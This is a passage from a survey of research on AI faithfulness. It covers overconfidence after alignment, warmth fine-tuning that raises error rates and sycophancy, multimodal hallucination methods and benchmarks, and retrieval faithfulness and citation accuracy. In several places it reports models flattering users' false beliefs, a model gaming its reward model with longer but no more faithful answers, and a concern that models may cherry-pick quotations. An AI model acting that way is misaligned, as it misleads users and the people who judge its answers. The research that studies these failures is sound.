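Judges also seem to prefer confident answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in the human preference data used for alignment. A model trained on such data could learn to leave out doubts that a reader needs. This isn't inevitable, since InstructGPT's labelers were told to reward humility, and that model sometimes hedged too much.

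Models tend to become overconfident during alignment training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions. That training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. The comparison can't show how much of the increase in calibration error came from training on judges' preferences, because instruction training usually includes supervised fine-tuning too.

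### Training for warmth

Many developers now train chatbots to sound warm and friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this makes them less accurate. They took 3,667 responses from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and instructed GPT-4o to make each response warmer while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They checked a sample of 50, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o.

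Every model made more errors afterwards. These are the average increases on four tests:

| Test | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories and disinformation) | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that error rates on plain questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. This is a substantial increase, since the original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions.

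The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when it expressed admiration for the model. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France. It was 12.1 points when the message contained both a false belief and an emotion.

Some of the warm models' answers neither corrected a myth nor clearly endorsed it. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, which GPT-3 had repeated on TruthfulQA. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

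Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether something other than warmth was responsible. Warm models wrote shorter answers, but allowing for length reduced the average increase only to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the increase. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold responses may have differed in other ways.

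They offer two possible causes. People often soften or omit unwelcome facts in conversation, so a model may have learned to associate warm language with doing so. Judges in preference training may also have rewarded warmth over correctness. The experiment used only SFT, without such judgements, but earlier preference training could have given the model a tendency that the warm examples strengthened.

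### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that fine-tuning on long chat conversations can lower accuracy whatever their tone, because the conversations are very different from short factual questions. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three small models of roughly 8 billion parameters each. One version of the training data kept the original responses, another made them all warm, and a third varied the tone to suit the subject. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the three models on the factual-question tests used in both studies, calculated from the published scores.

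| Test | Original responses | Warm | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 7.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| TriviaQA | 7.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| MedQA | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

Warm training did about as much damage as training on the original responses. Much of the loss in small models may therefore come from the conversations themselves.

This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn it. The cold models in the earlier study had also trained on chat conversations, and they lost little or no accuracy. That study also covered much larger models. The difference could come from the neutral training data, because GPT-4o rewrote the cold responses, whereas Shi and colleagues kept ChatGPT's original responses, which may have been poorer. Shi and colleagues were replying to the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, which had tested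 cold training on only two models.

Shi and colleagues also trained the three models on warm versions of 4,803 examples drawn from tasks like those in the tests. This hardly affected factual accuracy, with no model losing more than 3 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. On MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, all three warm models got worse, by 9 to 23 points. Warmth might therefore harm honesty more than knowledge, but this experiment had no neutral version for comparison, and in the larger experiment the warm models did better on MASK than the neutral ones.

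Their clearest evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy comes from an experiment without fine-tuning, so unsuitable training data can't explain the result. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every response, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. But the model got its best TriviaQA score when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, so developers may be able to keep a friendly tone without accepting more errors.

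## 2023 to 2026: keeping multimodal models faithful to images and video

A multimodal model accepts images, and often video or audio, as well as text. When asked what is in a photograph, it mainly has to report its input instead of recalling facts. Building these models around stronger language models did not at first make them more faithful. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, scored short captions from five multimodal models with CHAIR, the 2018 measure of absent objects. LLaVA, an early open model, named an absent object in 32.7 per cent of its captions, compared with 13.0 per cent in earlier work for OSCAR, an older and smaller captioning model.

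### How an image enters a language model

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. To use a photograph, a multimodal model has to turn it into vectors that the language model can process in the same way. In the usual design, a separate network called an image encoder divides the photograph into small squares and produces a vector $z_i$ for each one. A second component, the projection, converts these into the language model's input space. In LLaVA the projection is a single matrix $W$, learned in training:

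$$h_i = W z_i$$

One version of LLaVA takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into squares 14 pixels wide. That gives 24 rows of 24 squares, or 576 vectors. The language model then predicts each token of its answer from the image vectors, the user's question $x$ and the answer so far:

$$P(y_t \mid h_1, \ldots, h_{576},\; x,\; y_{<t})$$

An, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* that designs with an image encoder still dominate, although some newer models treat images and text as one stream of tokens from the start.

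### Two meanings of "alignment"

Developers usually train a multimodal model in three stages, and "alignment" can refer to the first or the last. According to the 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues, the first stage uses pairs of images and captions to align the image vectors with the language model's representations. Afterward, the vectors for a photograph of a dog should affect the language model much as the word "dog" does. The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers about images. The third, preference optimization, aligns the model with what people prefer.

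The first meaning is technical and concerns how well two kinds of data match, not anyone's intentions. But papers on hallucination often use both meanings at once. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) blame hallucination on "misalignment" between image and text, then try to reduce it by training on human preferences. They told annotators to choose the response with fewer hallucinations. This instruction appeared under the heading "Honesty", and its wording was close to the HHH definition.

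A model might correctly represent that a photograph contains no bench and still mention one because judges had rewarded fuller descriptions. Matching images and text better would not fix this error. A model trained to report only what it detects will also make mistakes if its encoder cannot distinguish a fork from a knife.

### Why a model may describe what is usually there

The language model inside a multimodal model has usually learned from text that bananas are yellow and that dining tables have chairs around them. It can often predict the next word well from the text alone, and the formula above doesn't force it to rely on the image.

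Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, showed models a picture of a black banana among other fruit. As the researchers added random noise to the picture, "black" became less probable as the banana's colour, and the models came to favour "yellow" and "green". Only the image had changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that models fall back on what is usual when the image is unclear.

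Models make the same kind of error with clear images. Li and colleagues found that, for four of the five models, the ten most common of MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object made up roughly half of the hallucinated objects. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, measured how often models hallucinated ten objects common in living rooms. The rate for LLaVA-1.5, an improved version of LLaVA, was 25.2 per cent over all test images but 41.8 per cent for images of living rooms. The rates for GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading multimodal model at the time, were 8.2 and 19.4 per cent.

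Some of the training data made this worse. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's fine-tuning conversations about images, using only captions and the positions of labelled objects. Without access to the images, it got some details wrong. Sun and colleagues also suspect that training a model on descriptions of details it cannot make out teaches it to guess, as unfamiliar facts may do in ordinary fine-tuning.

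Inventing an object is only one way to misdescribe an image. Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a sofa:

- "A cat on a sofa" is an **object** error.
- "A black dog on a sofa" is an **attribute** error. The dog is there, but its colour is wrong.
- "A brown dog under a sofa" is a **relation** error. The dog and the sofa are both there, but not in that arrangement.

Researchers often count wrong numbers and actions separately. A test that covers only objects would have missed most of the errors in the 1,400 corrected responses from *RLHF-V* mentioned earlier.

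### POPE: yes-or-no questions about objects

CHAIR scores depend heavily on how a researcher asks for the caption. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", 10.5 per cent of the objects it mentioned were not in the image, compared with 18.8 per cent when they asked for "a brief description". They proposed a simpler test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in which the model answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

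For each of 500 MSCOCO images, POPE asks about three objects that are present and three that are not. It has three versions, which choose the absent objects differently:

- **Random** picks any absent objects.
- **Popular** picks the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial** picks the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

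Suppose a photograph shows a person eating pizza with a fork at a dining table. A random question might be about a zebra, a popular one about a car, and adversarial ones about a chair, a cup and a knife, none of which is visible. If a model answers "yes" for the person, pizza, fork, chair and cup, and "no" for the knife, three of its five "yes" answers are right, so its precision is 60 per cent. Its recall is 100 per cent because it answered "yes" for all three visible objects it was asked about. POPE combines precision and recall in an F1 score, here 75 per cent, as F1@K does for long answers.

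These are the F1 scores of four of the models that Li and colleagues tested, as percentages:

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Share of "yes" answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 89.3 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 69.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| LLaVA | 68.7 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 |

The scores fall from left to right, as expected if models tend to guess common and related objects. A program that ignored the image and always answered "yes" would have 50 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall, for an F1 of 66.7. A score in the sixties therefore indicates almost no ability to tell whether an object is present. MultiModal-GPT always answered "yes", and LLaVA almost always did.

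This also weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues reported that LLaVA's F1 varied much less than its CHAIR score when they reworded the prompt. A model that says "yes" to nearly everything will get nearly the same F1 however the question is worded.

Asking about more absent objects would expose a model that always answers "yes". For example, *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) used POPE alongside a similar set of 9,000 questions with three absent objects for every present one. Such a model would have an F1 of only 40 per cent on those questions.

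A more serious objection is that a model may correctly say an object is absent when asked, yet still include it in a description. Sun and colleagues found that models' yes-or-no answers sometimes disagreed with their own detailed descriptions. Li and colleagues had checked for this and found close agreement. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had said were absent, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445. But InstructBLIP's captions averaged fewer than nine words in the same paper's CHAIR test, so they had little room for contradictions.

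POPE also tests only whether objects are present, although *H-POPE* (2024) extends the approach to attributes. Developers can train for the test as well. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 160,000 questions in POPE's format before reporting a higher POPE score. Its method also raised the score after training on a different task, which is better evidence of a general improvement.

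### LLaVA-RLHF: captions for the reward model

Sun and colleagues believed their model, LLaVA-RLHF, was the first multimodal model successfully trained with RLHF. They collected 10,000 human comparisons of LLaVA's responses for about $3,000 and used them to train a reward model.

This reward model started as a copy of the model it was supposed to score, so it had similar trouble interpreting images. In one example, a user asks about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle is parked and has no rider. A reward model that misses this may reward a confident answer. In early experiments, the language model learned to get higher rewards by writing longer responses that were no more faithful.

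They gave the reward model more information than the language model had. For many images, it received five human-written captions, so it could detect a conflict between an invented rider in a response and a caption about a parked motorcycle. For questions with a known answer, such as multiple-choice ones, a separate rule penalised wrong answers. Another penalty discouraged long responses. The reinforcement learning used 50,000 conversations about images and 22,000 questions with known answers.

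To measure the result, they wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions covering attributes, counting, spatial relations and other common sources of error. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model's scores changed. LLaVA-Bench measures general response quality.

| Training | MMHal-Bench | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on LLaVA's original data | 1.3 | 76.0 | 81.0 |
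| SFT with human-annotated data added | 1.8 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
| The same, then ordinary RLHF | 1.8 | 82.7 | 93.4 |
| The same, then RLHF with captions and penalties | 2.1 | 81.5 | 94.1 |

Ordinary RLHF made the responses look much better but did not reduce hallucination, even though the people comparing responses were told to put accuracy first. Adding the captions and penalties helped, but better SFT data accounted for more of the gain on MMHal-Bench. Sun and colleagues added the captions and penalties together, so it is hard to tell how much the captions contributed. A caption also leaves out most of a scene, so the reward model might score a true detail as if it were invented.

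The benchmark has a similar weakness because GPT-4 judged answers without seeing the images, relying on a list of objects and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues found that its judgements of two models agreed with human judgements 94 per cent of the time. But Yu, Yao and colleagues concluded that the written information was too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, and used human judges instead.

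### RLHF-V: correcting the wrong words

Comparing two long descriptions can be difficult. One might give the wrong time on a clock while the other mentions a chair that isn't there, and choosing between them doesn't give the model the right time or identify the wrong words. Yu, Yao and colleagues had people correct the response instead. They used the corrected version as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one, so the two differed only where the original was wrong.

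They collected corrections for about 1,400 prompts, using responses from a model called Muffin. The responses averaged 64 words, with between two and three corrected segments each. Ordinary DPO gives every token the same weight, so the many unchanged words could dilute the lesson. *RLHF-V* replaced the usual log probability of a response with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

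Here $x$ includes both the image and the prompt, $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens, and $y_c$ contains the corrected ones. The weight $\gamma$ was 5, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$ stops longer responses from scoring higher. If 4 of 60 tokens were corrected, they would make up about 7 per cent of an unweighted average, but with $\gamma = 5$ they would count as 20 out of 76, or 26 per cent.

Human judges then checked responses to 146 prompts for hallucinations of any kind. The share of responses with at least one hallucination fell from 74.7 per cent for Muffin to 55.5 per cent for the paper's model. The 34.8 per cent reduction reported in the paper's abstract is the relative fall in object errors alone, from 33.6 to 21.9 per cent of responses. GPT-4V had a lower overall rate, at 45.9 per cent.

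Other versions of the model show where the improvement came from. Fine-tuning Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of human-written answers about images, lowered the rate from 74.7 to 65.1 per cent before any preference training. Training on the corrections with ordinary DPO lowered it to 57.5, and putting extra weight on the corrected words lowered it to 55.5. The corrections mattered more than the extra weight, whose effect amounts to about three responses out of 146 and could easily be chance.

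Yu, Yao and colleagues also stopped randomly cropping training images, a common way to add variety. If a crop removes a dog but the text still mentions it, the model learns to describe something that isn't there. Restoring the cropping raised the hallucination rate from 55.5 to 59.6 per cent.

### Preference training that ignored the image

By 2024, many researchers were applying DPO to multimodal models, with inconsistent results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, found a likely reason when they removed all the images from a set of 10,000 preference pairs. Bunny, a small model, scored about the same on MMHal-Bench whether it was trained on the text alone or with the images. The model had apparently learned which responses sound better without learning which ones fit the image.

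The DPO loss allows this because it compares two responses to the same image. If the preferred responses tend to be more cautious, for example, a model can lower the loss by becoming more cautious about every image. Wang and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the response fixed and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, q)}\right)$$

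The question is $q$, the preferred response is $y_w$, and $m_w$ is the original image. The rejected image $m_l$ is a random crop of less than 20 per cent of the original. Cropping caused problems for *RLHF-V*, but it is useful here because the loss treats the cropped image as a poor match for the text.

Suppose the preferred response says that a banana is black. If training makes this response twice as likely for both images, the two logarithms are equal and the term does not fall. To reduce the term, the model has to make "black" more likely with the full picture than with a crop that may not show the banana, which general caution or a pleasant style would not do.

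Another term discourages the preferred response's probability from dropping below its value at the start of training. Ordinary DPO can cause such a drop because its loss also decreases when both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability drops further.

On Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions, 43.0 per cent of Bunny's responses originally named an absent object. Ordinary DPO left the rate at 44.3 per cent, while mDPO reduced it to 27.0. Part of this reduction may have come from describing less of each image, since the share of the objects in the images that Bunny mentioned on another test, AMBER, fell from 75.6 to 67.4 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 improved with mDPO without such a fall.

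In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) identified a different problem: many preference pairs are too easy. If the rejected response is obviously wrong, the model soon learns to reject it, and further training on such pairs can damage its other abilities.

Their method uses two existing models to estimate how easy each pair is. CLIP scores how well a text matches an image, and a multimodal model gives the probability of each response. A large gap between the two responses on these measures suggests an easy pair. The method multiplies $\beta$ in the DPO loss by a number between 1 and 2, higher for easier pairs. With a higher $\beta$, a smaller change in the model is enough to make the loss small, so easy pairs stop influencing training sooner.

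The table compares these methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, using figures from Qiu and colleagues. The first two columns of results give the percentage of responses with a hallucination, and GQA measures accuracy on questions that require reasoning about images.

| Training | Pairs | Object HalBench | AMBER | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.7 | 36.4 | 62.0 |
| DPO | 10,000 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 59.8 |
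| DA-DPO | 10,000 | 48.3 | 29.7 | 60.3 |
| mDPO | 10,000 | 35.7 | 24.5 | not reported |
| DPO | 180,000 | 43.3 | 35.7 | 45.3 |
| DA-DPO | 180,000 | 39.7 | 28.0 | 59.8 |

(Another table in the same paper gives 37.7 instead of 39.7 for the last Object HalBench result.)

With the larger dataset, DA-DPO mainly helped by preventing most of the damage to other abilities. On 10,000 similarly chosen pairs, requiring the model to use the image reduced hallucination far more than adjusting for difficulty did. Qiu and colleagues say the two methods address separate problems, so developers could presumably combine them.

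POPE scores barely reflected this improvement. LLaVA-1.5's score rose only from 85.8 to 85.9 after DA-DPO training on 180,000 pairs, although its long descriptions mentioned far fewer absent objects. Sun and colleagues' final model had lost a little on POPE while improving on MMHal-Bench, so POPE alone would have given developers no reason to use either method.

The survey by Yu and colleagues describes other ways to make preference training depend on the image. CHiP creates rejected images by cropping, rotating or adding noise to the originals, and also compares responses at the level of segments and tokens. SymDPO is for prompts that contain worked examples. It replaces the answers in those examples with unrelated words, so the model has to use the pictures and cannot copy a familiar text pattern.

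### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng and colleagues proposed a method that needs no further training. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) changes how software picks each word of the answer. It runs the model once with the original image $v$ and once with a noisy copy $v'$, then favours words that the clear image supports more strongly than the noisy one does:

$$p_{\text{vcd}}(y \mid v, v', x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid v', x)\big]$$

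A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token $y$, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. When $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives ordinary decoding. Leng and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, which doubles the score from the clear image and subtracts the score from the noisy one.

Here is a made-up example for the black banana, with only four possible words:

| Word | Score, clear image | Ordinary probability | Score, noisy image | Contrastive score | Final probability |
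|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3.0 | 50.7% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 10.8% |
| black | 2.8 | 41.5% | 1.0 | 4.6 | 88.3% |
| green | 1.0 | 6.9% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.9% |
| purple | −1.0 | 0.9% | −6.0 | 4.0 | removed |

Ordinary decoding would most often produce "yellow". The noise raises the score for "yellow" and lowers the score for "black", which suggests that "yellow" comes from a learned association and "black" from the image. After the subtraction, "black" is much more likely.

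"Purple" was very unlikely with the clear image but even less likely with the noisy one, so the subtraction alone would give it a high score and a final probability of about 33 per cent. To prevent this, VCD removes any word whose probability with the clear image is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. With the usual setting of one tenth, the threshold here is 5.1 per cent, and only "purple" falls below it.

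The method could also penalise a correct answer. If the banana were yellow, the model would favour "yellow" even with the noisy image, and subtracting that score would lower the score of the correct word. The safeguard helps here as well, because the model still chooses a word if it is so confident in it that every alternative falls below the threshold.

Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE across three families of models. But their baseline sampled from all possible words, while VCD includes a safeguard that removes unlikely ones. The safeguard alone could account for some of the gain. The results for longer answers are modest. In figures that Wang and colleagues collected from other papers, VCD lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's detailed descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image from 53.6 to 48.8 per cent, and left its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench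 at 54 per cent. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes that contrastive decoding reduces object hallucination at all.

### Long answers, reasoning and video

Long answers contain more hallucinations than short ones. Sun and colleagues saw this when RLHF made responses longer, and Yu, Yao and colleagues saw it when they compared detailed descriptions with brief answers. One reason is that a longer answer makes more claims. Another may be that the model predicts each new word partly from the words it has already written. The 576 image vectors stay the same as that text grows, so the text could come to influence predictions more than the image does.

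If so, models that write out long reasoning before answering might be especially likely to drift away from the image, but the evidence here does not settle whether they do. Yu and colleagues' survey lists many projects from early 2025 that used reinforcement learning to train multimodal models to reason. In one of them, LMM-R1, training on mathematics problems without images improved scores on problems with images. This shows that better reasoning can help with visual problems, but scores based only on final answers do not show whether the reasoning described the image correctly. *DA-DPO* and the earlier training studies above measured hallucination in descriptions and short answers, not in long reasoning.

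Newer models do not necessarily produce fewer flawed descriptions. Qiu and colleagues also tested LLaVA-OneVision, a 2024 model of the same size as the smaller LLaVA-1.5. Before preference training, 70.4 per cent of its AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 36.4 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. However, it mentioned 74.8 per cent of the objects in the images, compared with 51.0 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, and on Object HalBench only 8.1 per cent of the objects it named were absent, compared with 15.9 per cent. LLaVA-OneVision was more accurate per object, but it said so much more that its descriptions were more likely to contain an error. DA-DPO reduced the share of its AMBER descriptions with hallucinations to 51.8 per cent.

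These figures are a poor guide to the largest current systems. LLaVA-OneVision has 7 billion parameters, while An and colleagues report about a trillion for Kimi K2.5, an open multimodal model from January 2026.

Video makes faithfulness harder because a model must also report when things happen. If a woman opens a door and then switches on a light, a description that reverses the two events would still name every object correctly and pass a test like CHAIR. Video also adds far more input than a single image. At 576 vectors, or image tokens, per frame and one frame per second, a one-minute clip would add 34,560 tokens. An and colleagues warn that large numbers of image tokens can overwhelm a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next word.

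Yu and colleagues consider hallucination a greater risk in video than in single images, but report that DPO has reduced it in video too. MIA-DPO, a method for prompts with several images, builds training examples by combining unrelated pictures into sequences, grids or pictures within pictures. It then uses the model's attention to choose rejected responses, so that training can discourage answers based on the wrong picture.

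## 2021 to 2026: keeping answers faithful to supplied text

Software can give a language model documents to consult, such as search results, a company's manuals or a patient's notes, so that it doesn't have to answer from its weights alone. This can prevent many factual errors, but the accuracy of the answer then depends on whether the documents are right and whether the model reports them faithfully.

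### How retrieval works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), and most people now call it RAG. A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits a collection of documents into short passages and represents each one as a vector, so that passages on similar subjects have similar vectors.
2. It represents the user's question as a vector too, and finds the passages closest to it.
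3. It puts those passages into the prompt along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer.

In one version of the original method, the model considers each passage $z$ separately, and the system weights the results by how relevant each passage seems to the question $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the search gives a weight of 0.7 to a correct page and 0.3 to the faulty history of Paris. If the model answers "1889" with probability 0.9 after reading the correct page and 0.1 after reading the faulty one, the overall probability of "1889" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. Many current systems instead put all the passages into one prompt and leave the model to weigh them.

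Retrieval works very well for short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with web search correctly answered 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA, a test of such questions. About 3 per cent of the test's entries are thought to contain errors, so there is little room for improvement.

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the relevant passage, the passage may have been wrong, or the model may have misreported a good passage. Only misreporting is a failure of faithfulness.

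### Training models to show their evidence

In 2021 and 2022, developers began training models to cite their evidence, partly so that people could judge answers on subjects they knew little about. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI built *WebGPT* (2021), a version of GPT-3 that searched the web with text commands, saved quotations, and wrote a long answer citing them. The team trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the final tests, judges preferred the best model's answers 56 per cent of the time when comparing them with answers by the people who had demonstrated the task.

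*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supported its answers with word-for-word quotations. Software constrained the quotations to match the source, so the model could not make one up, though it could still choose a poor one. Judges found 80 per cent of its answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67 per cent of its answers to questions that needed longer explanations. When the model declined the third of questions it was least sure about, those figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent.

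Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from later in 2022, could decide during a conversation whether to search. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained it on people's preferences and their judgements of whether it broke specific rules. When it answered factual questions with evidence, the evidence supported the answer 78 per cent of the time.

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA and concluded that a claim can be supported by evidence and still be false. If a search returns the faulty history of Paris, a model can answer "1899" and quote the history exactly. A judge who checks only whether the quotation supports the answer will approve the answer.

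Nakano and colleagues were also concerned that training may reward a model for choosing convincing quotations even if most of the evidence points the other way, because the judge sees only the quotations the model selected. A model could learn to do this without inventing anything, so checking its answers would require searching for evidence it had left out, which is much more work than reading its references.

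### When a document contradicts the model's knowledge

A knowledge conflict occurs when the supplied text contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues created such conflicts for *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) by replacing the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. A model that relied on the passage would give the new name, but models often gave the original one from memory. Adding altered passages to the training data made the models rely less on memory.

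Xie, Zhang and colleagues found in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) that language models readily followed a coherent passage that contradicted what they had learned in training when it was the only evidence supplied. When given several passages that disagreed, the models tended to follow the ones that matched what they had learned.

Training a model to favour supplied text over its own knowledge helps when that knowledge is out of date, but it could also make the model easier to mislead with a false web page. The right behaviour also depends on the request. If a user asks what a document says, the model should answer from the document, but a user who asks what is true probably wants to know that the document conflicts with the model's knowledge.

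### Tests with a supplied document

RAGTruth, a 2024 dataset, contains six language models' summaries of texts, answers to questions about passages and descriptions of structured data. Human annotators marked every span that the supplied material contradicted or did not support. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) note that a true statement can count as a hallucination under this rule, as it did in the study of BBC summaries. They call all such spans "intrinsic" hallucinations, including unsupported additions that researchers in 2020 would have called extrinsic.

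The annotations apply only to those responses, which came from models such as Llama 2, so RAGTruth is more useful for testing ways to detect hallucinations than for ranking current models. Agnimo and colleagues used it, along with three tests from *HalluLens*, to evaluate 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, and found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. This is a problem for systems that use uncertainty to decide when to search for more information, because a model can misreport a document even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

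Jacovi, Wang and colleagues at Google described FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests new responses, in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). Each of its 1,719 prompts includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens and requires the model to answer from that document alone. Three language models from different companies act as judges, which reduces the effect of any one judge favouring its own style. They first disqualify responses that do not properly address the request, so that a model cannot score well by saying almost nothing. They then check whether the document supports the remaining responses.

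Fan and colleagues object that tests of this kind partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only the document. A model that adds a true fact from memory may have failed to follow the instruction without being prone to making things up. This is a fair point about the cause of the error, but the cause matters less to an editor who needs to know what the document contains.

### HalluHard: whether the cited source supports the claim

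*HalluHard* tests open-ended answers that the model must support with its own citations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers.

For the first three subjects, an automatic judge splits the answers into claims and makes two checks on each:

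- **Reference.** Does the cited source exist, with the details the model gave?
- **Content.** Does the source support the claim?

A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. The judge can open full documents, including PDFs, and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has completed five rounds. Older automatic judges usually received only the short extracts shown by a search engine, which may leave out the relevant sentence. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge reads the whole response and looks for packages or functions that do not exist.

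To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored answers to 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three cited subjects, checking up to five claims per answer. The table shows the percentage of claims (or, for programming, responses) that contained a hallucination, for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
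| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search lowered both averages substantially, but with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

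The table below shows the results of the two checks on the research questions. The first two columns of percentages are published figures, and the last can be calculated from them and the overall rates. For Opus 4.5 without search, 84.0 per cent of claims failed at least one check and 38.6 per cent failed the reference check, so 45.4 per cent had a sound reference that did not support the claim. That is 74 per cent of the claims that had a sound reference (61.4 per cent of the total).

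| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Unsupported, among claims with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 66 |
| The same, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 74 |
| The same, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 24 |

With search, both models nearly always cited real sources. Search also made Opus 4.5's real sources far more likely to support its claims. GPT-5.2 improved less, and about half of its claims with a real source still went beyond what was in the source. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists would miss these errors.

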